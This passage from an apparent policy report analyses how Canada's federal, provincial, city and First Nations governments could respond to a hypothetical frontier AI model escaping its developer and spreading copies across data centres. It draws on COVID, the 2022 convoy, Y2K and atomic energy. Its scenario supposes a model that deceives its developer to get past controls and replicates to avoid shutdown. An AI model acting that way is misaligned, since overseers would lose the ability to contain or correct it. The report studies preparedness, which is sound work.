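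Provinces already use these powers to decide how fast AI infrastructure grows. Since 2023, new customers in Quebec who want five megawatts or more have needed a minister's permission. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to 1,200 megawatts through 2028. A big AI data centre can use hundreds of megawatts, so a premier could stall a federal plan for Canadian computing capacity by leaving its data centres waiting for power.

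Parliament's strongest power here is criminal law. Parliament could make it a crime to train or release certain dangerous models anywhere in Canada, without the provinces' consent. But criminal law works through prohibitions and penalties, and a court might object if Parliament used it to run a detailed licensing system for an industry.

Ottawa can sign an AI treaty by itself, but it may not be able to carry it out alone. A 1937 ruling established that signing a treaty gives Parliament no new power to implement it. If Canada led the international talks that AIGS wants and they produced a duty to inspect data centres, Ottawa would need either an existing federal power that covered inspections or matching provincial laws. Because Ottawa might depend on those laws, foreign negotiators would reasonably ask which premiers had agreed.

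Of the three provinces in the scenario, Ontario and Quebec have their own provincial police, while Alberta contracts much of that work to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force. The RCMP also has federal units that investigate national security and serious cybercrime cases across the country. Officers in those units could seek warrants in all three provinces, but they might need local police to secure the buildings.

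### Peace, order and good government

Parliament also has a general power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. Judges have kept it narrow, because a broad reading would let Parliament take over the provinces' powers. Two branches of it are relevant to AI, one for emergencies and one for matters of national concern.

The leading peacetime case on emergencies concerned inflation. In 1975, with prices rising by more than 10% a year, Pierre Trudeau's government introduced temporary controls on wages, prices and profits, including many that provinces would normally regulate. The Supreme Court upheld the controls in 1976. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Inflation Act Reference*, Justice Jean Beetz defined the emergency power as "concurrent and paramount", meaning that both levels of government may legislate, but federal law prevails if their laws conflict.

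Justice Beetz dissented because he thought Parliament had not clearly said there was an emergency. The majority asked only whether Parliament had a rational basis for believing there was one. Lyon (2018), in *The Anti-Inflation Act Reference*, concluded that the emergency doctrine covers more than "war, famine and pestilence". Parliament could probably use the doctrine to pass a temporary AI law, especially if the law declared an emergency in its preamble and set an end date. A court might well accept such a law more readily than a cabinet declaration under the Emergencies Act, which has stricter tests that Parliament wrote to restrain ministers.

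Parliament has permanent authority over matters of national concern, which would suit AI development better. The main recent case concerns a 2018 carbon pricing law that required provinces to price greenhouse gas emissions to a federal minimum standard. Ottawa imposed its own price where they did not. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021) explains that the law implemented Canada's commitments under the Paris Agreement. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged it in court.

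Chief Justice Richard Wagner and five colleagues upheld the law. They required a matter of national concern to be specific, clearly different from what provinces normally regulate, and beyond the provinces' power to handle even together. One province's refusal to take part must also seriously harm people elsewhere, and the effect on provincial powers must be acceptable. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that the subject could be a national concern but dissented in part because she thought the law as written gave cabinet too much discretion. Two other judges dissented more fully.

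"Artificial intelligence" would almost certainly fail this test, because it reaches into schools, hospitals, contracts and nearly everything else that provinces regulate. Minimum safety standards for training frontier models are more likely to pass. A handful of companies train these models, and if one province let them skip the standards, an escaped model could harm people in all the others. But courts have accepted few matters of national concern, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes, the Federal Government Can Put a Price on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021) points out. Côté's objection could also be raised against an AI law that leaves the details to ministers.

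Winning in court does not make a policy last. Mark Carney's government ended the consumer carbon charge in April 2025, four years after Ottawa won the court case over carbon pricing, because the charge had become too unpopular to defend.

### What Ottawa must ask before it declares an emergency

An escaped model fits best under the public welfare part of the Emergencies Act. Before declaring a public welfare emergency, the federal cabinet must consult the cabinet of every province where the direct effects occur. If those effects occur only or mainly in one province, it cannot declare the emergency until that province says the emergency exceeds its capacity or authority, according to the act's text on the Government of Canada's website.

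These rules could complicate the response to an AI emergency. Nobody has decided whether the "direct effects" of an escaped model occur where the servers are or where the victims live. If most of the Canadian copies were in Quebec, lawyers could argue that Quebec's agreement was necessary, even though copies in Alberta might be just as dangerous. Unless the effects reach the whole country, the declaration must also name the affected area, and cabinet can use its powers only in that area. If the model then moved to Manitoba, ministers would have to consult Manitoba and amend the declaration before they could use those powers there.

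In a public order emergency that affects more than one province, cabinet may consult a province after the declaration if waiting would undermine the response. Public welfare emergencies have no such exception, so Ottawa would have to call all the affected premiers before declaring one, even though copies of an escaped model could move in minutes. When several provinces are affected, however, the law requires Ottawa only to consult them, not to get their consent. One conference call might be enough if the premiers already understood what an escaped model was.

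A declaration would still leave the provinces with a lot of control. Under the Government of Canada text, for each kind of emergency that might apply, federal orders must not "unduly impair" a province's own emergency measures, and provincial and municipal police stay under their usual commanders. Ottawa could order a company to hand over equipment, but could not order the Ontario Provincial Police to collect it. The maximum fine for disobeying is $5,000, which would hardly deter a cloud company, though the maximum prison sentence of five years might deter its managers.

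### Applying the rules to the escaped model

| Action | Who can order it | Where consent is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend suspicious accounts | The cloud companies | None, but officials can only ask |
| Search or seize servers | A judge, when police apply for a warrant | None from the province; each police force keeps its own commanders |
| Close a data centre | The province, under its own emergency law; perhaps the federal cabinet after a declaration | Ottawa must consult affected provinces, and needs one province's agreement if the effects are mainly there |
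| Cut a data centre's electricity | The province or its utility; perhaps Ottawa after a declaration | As above |
| Block the copies' internet traffic | Ottawa, if Parliament has given a minister that power | None from the provinces |
| Move hospitals to backup systems | Provincial health ministries and hospitals | Federal helpers normally wait for a provincial request |
| Enter a data centre on a First Nation's reserve | The First Nation's council, or a judge by warrant | The council's, unless officers have a warrant or another legal power |
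| Stop the copies in Dublin and Singapore | The Irish and Singaporean authorities | Both governments'; Ottawa can only ask |

A province might be able to act sooner than Ottawa. Ontario's emergency law has long covered dangers caused by "an accident or an act whether intentional or otherwise", so its ministers would not need to know whether the model had escaped by itself or been stolen. They could also close a business. But an order from Toronto has no force in Montreal or Calgary. Ottawa's best argument that the emergency exceeded provincial capacity would be that no province could force all three shutdowns at once.

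Cutting the power to a data centre may not stop an AI model immediately, because most data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can keep servers running for hours or days. A utility that cut the power might disable a clinic on the same line while the model continued to run. Provinces therefore need people who can tell an operator which machines to isolate, as well as the authority to close the building.

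### Cities and First Nations

Cities control zoning and building permits, and some, including Toronto, Calgary and Edmonton, own the local electricity company. A city can therefore affect where a company builds a data centre, and its utility may notice a jump in a building's power use before Ottawa does. But provinces create municipalities and can overrule them. In Alberta, for instance, the province can cancel a local emergency declared by a municipality, according to Canadian Legal FAQs. Quebec and Alberta also generally require municipalities to get provincial permission before they sign agreements with Ottawa, so Ottawa could not bypass those two provinces by dealing directly with Montreal or Calgary on an AI plan.

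First Nations have some influence of their own because they have rights over land where companies want to build, and some own shares in power lines. Under the federal Indian Act, a First Nation's council can make by-laws to protect residents' health on its reserve, a power that *Governing Emergencies* identifies as relevant to emergency management. Governments must also consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their treaty or other constitutional rights. In January 2025, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation publicly objected to a huge proposed data centre in northern Alberta, saying it had not been properly consulted.

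The Emergencies Act does not mention First Nations governments or require Ottawa to notify them before it declares an emergency. This omission is hard to defend because a remote community may rely on a single internet connection for medical appointments and payments. A federal official who ordered a wide shutdown without calling the council could cut off both, and would not know whom to ask about alternatives. Parliament could fix this by adding First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments to the consultation rules and listing a number for officials to call before they act.

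### The premiers' refusal in 2020

The federal government first seriously consulted the premiers under the act in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Justin Trudeau wrote to ask them whether he should declare an emergency. The premiers held their own call to prepare a common position before speaking to him, and there was little debate when they did, according to CTV News' *Majority of premiers oppose using Emergencies Act after PM consults*. Scott Moe of Saskatchewan, who chaired the premiers' council, replied that provinces had found no current problem that required the act (CTV News' *'Neither necessary nor advisable'*). A federal briefing that July repeated the premiers' view (Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Management Act and Emergencies Act*, 2020).

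The premiers had some disagreements despite their common position. Premier Blaine Higgs of New Brunswick favoured a declaration because it would "unify our approach as a nation", Taylor (2020) reported, while Doug Ford of Ontario wanted provinces to be free to act by themselves. Ford's side largely prevailed, and provinces set different rules on schools, businesses and travel. The Atlantic provinces restricted entry from the rest of Canada.

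Ottawa still had a large role without a declaration. It sent soldiers to nursing homes in Quebec and Ontario when those provinces asked, and in July 2020 it agreed to give the provinces and territories about $19 billion for testing, protective equipment, child care and other needs. Provinces already ran the hospitals and could write their own health orders, so they needed money and extra staff. An escaped model would be different because provinces have almost no experts who could find a copy, and ten different responses would help it keep moving.

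### A "failure of federalism" in 2022

During the convoy protests, governments had plenty of legal power but argued about who should use it. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, wrote that the events could be seen as "a failure of federalism" (CTV News' *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*).

Eric Champagne, a professor of public administration, described the quarrel in Policy Options (2023). The protesters were angry mainly at the prime minister, but they had parked on a city-managed street. The federal government thought Ontario had not grasped how serious the protest was. Ontario blamed the mayor and police chief, and complained that the federal government had not sent enough help. The city blamed both governments for sharing too little intelligence and sending too few officers. The RCMP gave other police forces conflicting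 information.

Federal ministers held three "trilateral" meetings between 7 and 10 February 2022. The attendance list in Public Safety Canada's *Report to the Houses of Parliament* (2022) includes two federal ministers, the mayor, the city manager and the police chief, but nobody from the Ontario government, which has authority over both the city and its police. The inquiry found that Premier Doug Ford's absence made the situation significantly worse, according to PressProgress' *Emergencies Act Inquiry Points Blame at Doug Ford’s ‘Absence’*. Ford declared a provincial emergency on 11 February, and police reopened the blocked bridge at Windsor two days later.

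Trudeau consulted the premiers together on 14 February, the day he announced the declaration. Ontario, British Columbia, and Newfoundland and Labrador supported it. The other seven provinces said publicly that they opposed or did not need it. Moe asked Trudeau to apply it only in provinces that requested it, but cabinet applied it to the whole country. Federal ministers had spoken to provinces many times over the previous two weeks, but mostly about tow trucks, policing and border crossings. The premiers had hours to respond to the declaration itself. The Federal Court of Appeal has since stressed that the act's consultation rules are "essential" and "not mere rhetoric", according to Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026).

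The inquiry's finding about the Ottawa Police Services Board, which oversees the city's police, may be its most useful for AI. The board did not press for a plan to deal with a long occupation because it misunderstood its own role, reading the ban on interfering in daily policing too broadly. The police also resisted giving it information, and Rouleau concluded that the board could have ordered them to provide more. A provincial energy regulator asked to help isolate a data centre could easily misunderstand its role in the same way, since nobody has told it that an AI emergency might be its responsibility.

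Rouleau wanted governments to agree on how to share intelligence and to name a national coordinator for events that cross provincial borders. If an AI model escaped, governments would need this coordinator from the first hour to keep a single list of suspected copies. But Ottawa cannot carry out many of his 56 recommendations alone, because they fall to other governments or need their cooperation, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*.

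Ford also refused to testify before the federal inquiry, and a court accepted that his privilege as a member of Ontario's legislature protected him. *Interjurisdictional Accountability for Interjurisdictional Problems* proposes that Parliament allow a joint inquiry set up by all the affected governments, including Indigenous nations. A premier might find it harder to refuse questions from an inquiry that his own government had helped to create. After an AI emergency, the same inquiry could examine both a federal minister and a provincial utility, instead of leaving them to publish separate accounts.

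### Australia's National Cabinet

Australia created a body much like the one AIGS wants, though it had no seats for opposition leaders. In March 2020 Scott Morrison, the conservative prime minister, formed a National Cabinet with the leaders of the six states and two territories, several of whom belonged to the rival Labor Party. They met by video, often weekly, and quickly agreed on limits to gatherings, support for hospitals and quarantine for travellers.

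Australia's National Cabinet could not bind its members as an ordinary cabinet does. Members of an ordinary cabinet must defend its decisions or resign, but a premier could agree to a National Cabinet decision and then act differently. Within ten days of its creation, Victoria and New South Wales moved ahead of the group on closing schools and businesses. In 2021 the leaders agreed on a plan to relax restrictions as vaccination rates rose, but Western Australia kept its border largely closed until March 2022. Its premier had won a landslide election while the border was shut and had little reason to reopen it for the sake of national unity.

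Morrison's government also insisted that National Cabinet meetings had the same secrecy as federal cabinet meetings. Rex Patrick, an independent senator, requested documents under freedom of information law and challenged the refusal in a tribunal. In August 2021 a judge on the tribunal ruled that the National Cabinet was not a committee of the federal cabinet, because its members mostly answered to other governments and parliaments. The government proposed a law to restore the secrecy, but Parliament never passed it.

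An independent inquiry into Australia's pandemic response reported in October 2024. It praised the National Cabinet for bringing leaders together quickly, but found that their unity weakened over time and that differing state rules confused people. It also found that leaders had damaged public trust by not explaining the evidence behind their decisions. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because the government had told the panel not to examine decisions that states made alone, including some of the most disputed border closures.

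In an AI emergency, leaders would have better reasons for secrecy on the first day, but those reasons would fade within weeks. A Canadian version could publish each decision immediately and the advice behind it after, say, 30 days, removing only technical details.

### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's 16 states carry out most public health law. During the pandemic, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state leaders negotiated common rules by video conference, but these agreements were not legally binding by themselves. On 3 March 2021 they agreed on an "emergency brake", which required districts to bring back restrictions if they recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Several states then softened the rule or found exceptions.

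The leaders at the conferences also made mistakes under pressure. After about 12 hours of talks that ended early on 23 March, they announced an extended Easter shutdown. Employers and officials could not work out how to apply it. Merkel cancelled it the next day and apologized.

She then asked parliament to put the brake into federal law, which took effect on 23 April. Once a district had been above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions including a night curfew applied automatically. They ended after five working days below the limit. Schools closed at 165. The state governments' chamber disliked the law but let it pass, and the scheme expired on 30 June. In November 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld its main measures.

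Infections fell quickly that spring, but vaccination and warmer weather helped, so the law may deserve only part of the credit. Governments can still learn from its design. A published infection rate determined when a curfew began and ended, so no state leader had to announce an unpopular curfew and nobody had to negotiate its end. AI has no equivalent of the infection rate. A count of suspected copies would depend on how hard people had looked, and the developer might be the only one able to count. Governments could use a simpler trigger, such as an independent tester's confirmation that a model is running outside its developer's control.

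### Why joint decisions held or broke

Agreements among leaders held best when each government could carry out its own part and got something for it. Canadian provinces, for example, accepted federal money for things they already wanted to do, such as testing. Agreements broke down when one government had to bear most of the cost. In January 2025, Canada's first ministers issued a joint statement on Donald Trump's tariff threats, but Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, refused to sign because the others would not rule out restricting energy exports. Alberta also wants to attract $100 billion of investment in AI data centres, so it would probably object in the same way if other premiers wanted to limit them.

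Good relations between governments help less than one might expect. The Australian leaders talked constantly and still diverged, whereas Germany's federal law worked despite the states' irritation because they had to follow it. But Germany took weeks to turn the brake into federal law, and governments might have only a day to respond to an escaped model. Canada would therefore have to settle the awkward matters, including who pays for a wrongful shutdown, before an emergency.

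### Washington and the American states

American states have moved first on frontier AI, and the federal government has tried to stop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will generally allow only 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

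These laws might not require the company to report the escaped model. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody has been hurt at the start of the scenario. The company might still have to report the escape if the model had deceived its developer to get past the controls. California sends these reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which also manages wildfires and earthquakes, so they would reach people used to acting on warnings.

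Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed AI legislation despite the order.

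*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) gave Congress the most developed argument for federal control. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders, but reserve the development of frontier models for the federal government. He argued that a pork producer can build different pens to suit Californian buyers, but an AI developer cannot afford 50 training runs for 50 states. A large state's rules for training would therefore govern people who never voted for its legislators. In an essay version of the argument, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he contended that states may not step in even when Congress has failed to act.

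His point about training runs is strong against a law that dictates how a model must behave, but much weaker against the three state laws, because a company can publish one safety framework and send similar incident reports to several state governments without training a second model. His claim about an inactive Congress is also doubtful. In the pork case he discusses, the Supreme Court let California keep its law in 2023, although the law affected farmers across the country. If the federal government preempted the state laws without replacing them, governors would lose a source of early warning and get nothing in return.

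Governors have emergency powers that do not depend on AI laws. Colorado's governor declared an emergency in 2018 after ransomware hit the state's transportation department, and Louisiana's did so in 2019 after cyberattacks on schools. In 2025 Minnesota's governor sent the National Guard's cyber specialists to help St. Paul. A governor facing an escaped model could do the same, pay for urgent repairs and, in some states, take over private property.

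These powers apply only within the state, and many legislatures cut them back after disputes over COVID-19. Legislatures may have emergency roles of their own, since 35 state constitutions contain Cold War provisions for keeping government running after a disaster. States have almost never used these provisions, so it is unclear whether an AI attack would qualify. American states have one clear advantage over Canadian provinces, which is that a governor commands the state's National Guard, while a premier must ask Ottawa for military cyber specialists.

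### Three designs for Canada

| Design | On the first day | Legal force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing first ministers' table on AI | Leaders know the subject and one another, but still have to agree | None | A premier can refuse or change course |
| Signed agreement with fixed roles | Named officials start work without a meeting | Only as much as existing laws or new ones give it | Governments can withdraw, and some may never sign |
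| Federal override | One government orders every shutdown at once | Binding, if the courts uphold it | Needs experts Ottawa may lack, and provokes lawsuits |

A first ministers' table is the closest of the three to what AIGS proposed. It would cost little and could start next month. Since 2024 the law has let Canada's intelligence service share more information with provinces, so premiers could learn about threats that were once disclosed only within the federal government. But prime ministers call such meetings when they like, and premiers often use them to ask for money. If the table had to approve each shutdown, every shutdown would have to wait for the last leader to respond.

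A signed agreement would help more in the first hours. Each province would name one official with authority to order the isolation of a server, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Governments would agree beforehand on what evidence would justify an order, how to send an order to three provinces at once, and how to share the cost of mistakes. They would rehearse the procedure once a year with the main cloud companies, affected cities and First Nations.

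In the 1976 inflation case, the Supreme Court also held that Ontario's cabinet could not apply the federal controls to the province's public sector merely by signing an agreement with Ottawa. Lyon drew from this the general rule that when governments combine their legislative powers, both Parliament and the provincial legislatures must approve. An agreement that lets a federal official close an Ontario data centre therefore needs such approval, though an agreement to share phone numbers does not. Even an approved agreement can end, because a government cannot stop a legislature from changing the law. The Court applied this principle in 1991 when it allowed Parliament to limit payments it had promised to provinces under a cost-sharing agreement.

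Federal override appears to be the fastest option in theory. Ottawa could avoid some conflict by addressing its orders to companies rather than to provincial officials. Parliament might also declare data centres to be works "for the general advantage of Canada", a power it has used for nuclear facilities. That would be a drastic step, because data centres mostly store ordinary business and personal data, and several provinces would sue. Provincial officials might also be slow to help when Ottawa needed to know which hospitals used which servers.

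The signed agreement is the best foundation, with a first ministers' meeting twice a year to review exercise results and settle funding disputes. Ottawa should also have a narrow power to override a province that cannot or will not act within an agreed time, perhaps two hours. The override should apply only to named servers and last no more than a few days. Premiers will dislike it, but they might accept it more easily if they help write the conditions.

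Some provinces may refuse to sign an agreement. Ottawa could begin with those that host the most computing power and let the rest join after watching an exercise. A province that stayed out would leave a gap that could expose its neighbours to threats from a model. Its refusal would also strengthen Ottawa's case for a federal law, because the Supreme Court's test for a matter of national concern includes whether one province's refusal would endanger the others.

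## What do earlier technology emergencies and declarations show?

No government has had to deal with an escaped AI model, but several have acted on a dangerous technology or a slow-building threat before its worst effects arrived. In the 1940s, Canada and the United States took control of atomic energy. In the late 1990s, they fixed their computers for the year 2000 date change. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in 2019, but that declaration changed much less.

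### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

Eldorado Gold Mines, a Canadian company, mined ore at Great Bear Lake in the Northwest Territories and refined it at Port Hope, Ontario. It mainly wanted the radium, which hospitals used to treat cancer. The ore also contained uranium, which was worth little until physicists discovered nuclear fission in the late 1930s.

The federal government became the dominant force in Canadian uranium in 1942, according to *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry*. It secretly bought Eldorado that year and nationalized it in 1944 (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited*). In September 1943, it reserved all new discoveries of radioactive minerals for the Crown and banned private companies from staking claims to them (CIM Magazine's *The rush for Saskatchewan's uranium*). TIME's *Canada* later reported that ministers had kept secret their main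 reason for the expropriation, which was to guarantee uranium for American, British and Canadian work on the atomic bomb.

Eldorado was small, but the bomb project needed it. Science for Peace, a Canadian organization, describes Eldorado's Port Hope refinery as the only one in North America that could process ore from the Belgian Congo, the source of most of the uranium in the bombs dropped on Japan. Whoever controlled the refinery had influence over the project. C.D. Howe, the minister of munitions, also represented Canada on the committee that coordinated the three countries' work.

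Secrecy let Howe move fast, but it also hid problems. Canadians learned of the government's investigation of Eldorado only when two companies sued to stop it. Secrecy did not keep out spies either. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the atomic laboratory in Montreal. Nunn May had given the Soviets samples of uranium.

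After the war, both countries replaced their wartime arrangements with permanent laws. The first American bill would have given the armed forces a large role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. Information about weapons and production was secret from the moment anyone created it, unless the commission decided otherwise. The act also largely stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain and Canada, although both had helped build the bomb.

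Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and atomic bills from both chambers went to this one committee. This avoided the kind of quarrel that House committees had in December 2026 over who could question Nvidia's chief executive. But the members came to see themselves as champions of nuclear power. The commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress split the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

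Canada's Parliament passed the Atomic Energy Control Act in 1946, which created a control board and declared atomic energy works to be "for the general advantage of Canada". Under the constitution, such a declaration moves local works from provincial to federal jurisdiction, and this one had no end date. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that federal labour law applied to workers at Ontario's nuclear power stations, even though the province's utility ran them. Parliament replaced the 1946 act with a new law in 1997 and repeated the declaration.

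Federal jurisdiction outlasted federal ownership. Private companies were mining uranium again within a few years of the war, though in the 1950s they had to sell it through Eldorado. In 1988 Eldorado became part of a new company, Cameco, which governments later privatized. A premier could reasonably see this history as a warning that Ottawa does not return powers it takes in an emergency. A federal minister could reply that Ontario has owned nuclear stations for decades under federal safety rules, so Ottawa can control safety without controlling the industry.

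### Why governments cannot repeat this with AI

Governments paid for the atomic project, employed or hired its scientists, owned the results and were the only customers for its main product. In frontier AI, private companies pay for the research and sell the results to the public. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which the researchers say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The Canadian government could afford to buy a mining company in 1942, but it could not buy a leading AI laboratory, and nearly all of them are in other countries.

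Uranium is also easier to guard than a trained model. If a thief takes a kilogram of uranium, somebody can notice it is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models but does much less to contain a model that somebody has already copied.

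In 1946 governments could also restrict atomic energy without disrupting daily life, because no hospital or payroll office depended on it. Many now use AI, so a government that took over an AI laboratory would have to keep its ordinary services running while dealing with the dangerous model.

The Canadian legal technique might still be useful. In 1946 no province had a nuclear industry to lose. Parliament could also act early on AI by declaring only facilities that train frontier models, not every data centre, while Canada still has few such facilities. The provinces would have less reason to object now than after a company had spent billions of dollars on a site.

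### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that in 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class for four-year-olds, because a computer had recorded her birth year only as "88". People feared that on 1 January 2000 the same mistake would stop power stations, banks and hospitals all at once.

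Unlike AI, the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a known date and a known repair. Engineers had to find the faulty code, correct or replace it, and test the result. This was tedious and sometimes difficult, but it didn't require new science.

In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, a special assistant to the president, in charge. Koskinen could press federal agencies, but he had little power over private companies. The council set up more than 20 working groups for different parts of the economy, each led by a federal agency with help from trade associations. For instance, the energy department worked with electricity companies and the transport department with airlines.

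Companies were at first afraid to discuss their Y2K problems, because customers might sue them and competition authorities might object to rivals sharing information. In October 1998, Congress passed a law that limited companies' liability for Y2K information they disclosed in good faith and relieved some of their antitrust concerns. Industries then began checking one another's readiness. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), phone companies assessed the power companies, and banks assessed the phone companies.

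Over the new year, between 175 and 200 people staffed a national information centre. They rated every sector "green" by default, and reports of trouble could change the rating to yellow or red. The centre had no authority to make decisions, but many senior officials worked there and could have acted quickly. The President's Y2K council stayed open to watch for problems on 29 February, since some programs might not recognize 2000 as a leap year. It then closed, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

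Canada divided the work among several departments. An official told the House of Commons that the Treasury Board coordinated the effort, Industry Canada worked with companies, Foreign Affairs dealt with other countries, and National Defence planned for emergencies. Paul Thibault, who led the emergency planning, collected information from companies and provinces through federal departments and shared the first results with the provinces. He worked to deadlines of 30 June 1999 for repairs and 30 September for backup plans. In May he told MPs that electricity and water were on schedule but hospitals were behind on repairs.

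The Canadian Forces called their part of the plan Operation Abacus. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *INDY Committee Meeting* (1999), about 13,000 troops would be ready to move around the country, with another 1,500 people staffing the headquarters and keeping in touch with each provincial capital. The extra cost would be about $386 million, but four-fifths of that was for actually deploying the troops for up to 60 days. The general in charge, Raymond Henault, reminded MPs that soldiers support the people who repair essential services rather than doing the repairs themselves.

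To pay for some of this, the forces dropped non-essential tasks and devoted most of their 1999 training to Y2K. This put them on an emergency footing without a legal declaration, which is roughly what AIGS wants for AI. The change was easier to justify for Y2K than it would be for AI, because a general could promise that normal training would resume in 2000.

### Did Y2K need so much work?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, some American Medicare payments were late, and a spy satellite system worked badly for a time. The US had spent an estimated $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Canada's federal government had expected to spend about $1 billion (House of Commons of Canada) but spent about $2.5 billion. Lucienne Robillard, the responsible minister, said the country had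 no problems "because we spent that money", according to IT World Canada's *Reflecting on Y2K*.

The economist John Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither had serious failures. Many small businesses in richer countries also did little and were fine. He concluded that most organizations should have fixed systems only after they failed, except for a few critical ones.

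Quiggin also thought that governments could have known this earlier. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999 and most of the rest in 2000, which implied roughly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, he expected none to fail in 2000. This reasoning is incomplete because many organizations had repaired their most important systems first, which may explain the lack of reported critical failures in 1999.

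The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. It accepted that the lack of serious problems abroad was surprising and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could copy methods and tools from those that started early, and many temporarily turned back their computers' clocks. Multinational companies fixed their foreign offices and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Some organizations also switched to manual operation over the new year. Quiggin answered that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too, although some country had to go first for others to copy it.

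Tests before 2000 support both sides. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had problems, but a single faulty controller could stop a production line. Forecasters also overestimated how many chips built into other equipment would fail. Their estimate was 2% to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999, but had dropped to 0.001% by the end of 1999.

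None of the main participants was neutral. Martyn Thomas, who argues that the danger was real, led Y2K services for a large consulting firm. The officials who called the programmes a success had run them. Quiggin had written newspaper articles before 2000 saying the threat was exaggerated. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company, took a middle position. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC put the worldwide cost of exaggeration at $70 billion. That is about a fifth of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent.

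Repairing critical systems was probably worth the money, and checking almost everything else probably was not. It is hard to be more precise because, as Quiggin pointed out, neither the Australian nor the American government seriously compared the costs and benefits afterwards.

Waiting for something to break is also reasonable for most AI faults. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, the company can correct the mistake. This approach fails for an escaped model, because its copies may keep spreading while engineers work on a fix. An AI programme should therefore spend heavily on the few failures that might be irreversible and leave the rest to ordinary product testing.

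Y2K also shows how hard it is to prove that preparation worked. If a Canadian task force prevented an AI model from escaping, critics could say that no model would have escaped anyway. Ministers can therefore choose measures of success beforehand, such as how long it takes in an exercise to isolate a server in three provinces. A fall from two days to two hours would show progress even if no emergency ever came.

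They should also be careful about trusting what organizations report about themselves. After the new year, 32 countries, including Canada, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services found incidents in many of them. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report a problem they could quietly fix. AI companies have the same reason to stay silent about a failed safeguard, so protecting them from lawsuits may not be enough without a legal duty to report.

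### Climate emergency declarations

On 17 June 2019 the Canadian House of Commons voted 186 to 63 to declare a national climate emergency. The Liberal government proposed the motion, and the Conservatives opposed it. It called on Canada to meet its emissions target under the Paris Agreement and to make deeper cuts later. The declaration was political and had no legal effect.

The next day, cabinet approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, which carries oil from Alberta to the coast of British Columbia. The federal government had bought the pipeline in 2018. Ministers said Canada could sell oil while it moved to cleaner energy, and promised to spend the pipeline's profits on that transition. The motion did not mention pipelines, so the approval did not strictly contradict it. But it is hard for the public to take an emergency seriously when it does not affect a major decision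 made the next day.

Canada did adopt stronger climate policies later. In 2021 it set a tougher target for 2030 and passed a law requiring governments to plan for net zero emissions by 2050. The declaration may have helped, but so might the 2019 election or the US return to the Paris Agreement. Britain's case is also unclear. Its House of Commons declared an emergency on 1 May 2019. The next day, the government's climate advisers recommended a target of net zero by 2050 in a report that ministers had requested the previous October, and in June Parliament made that target law.

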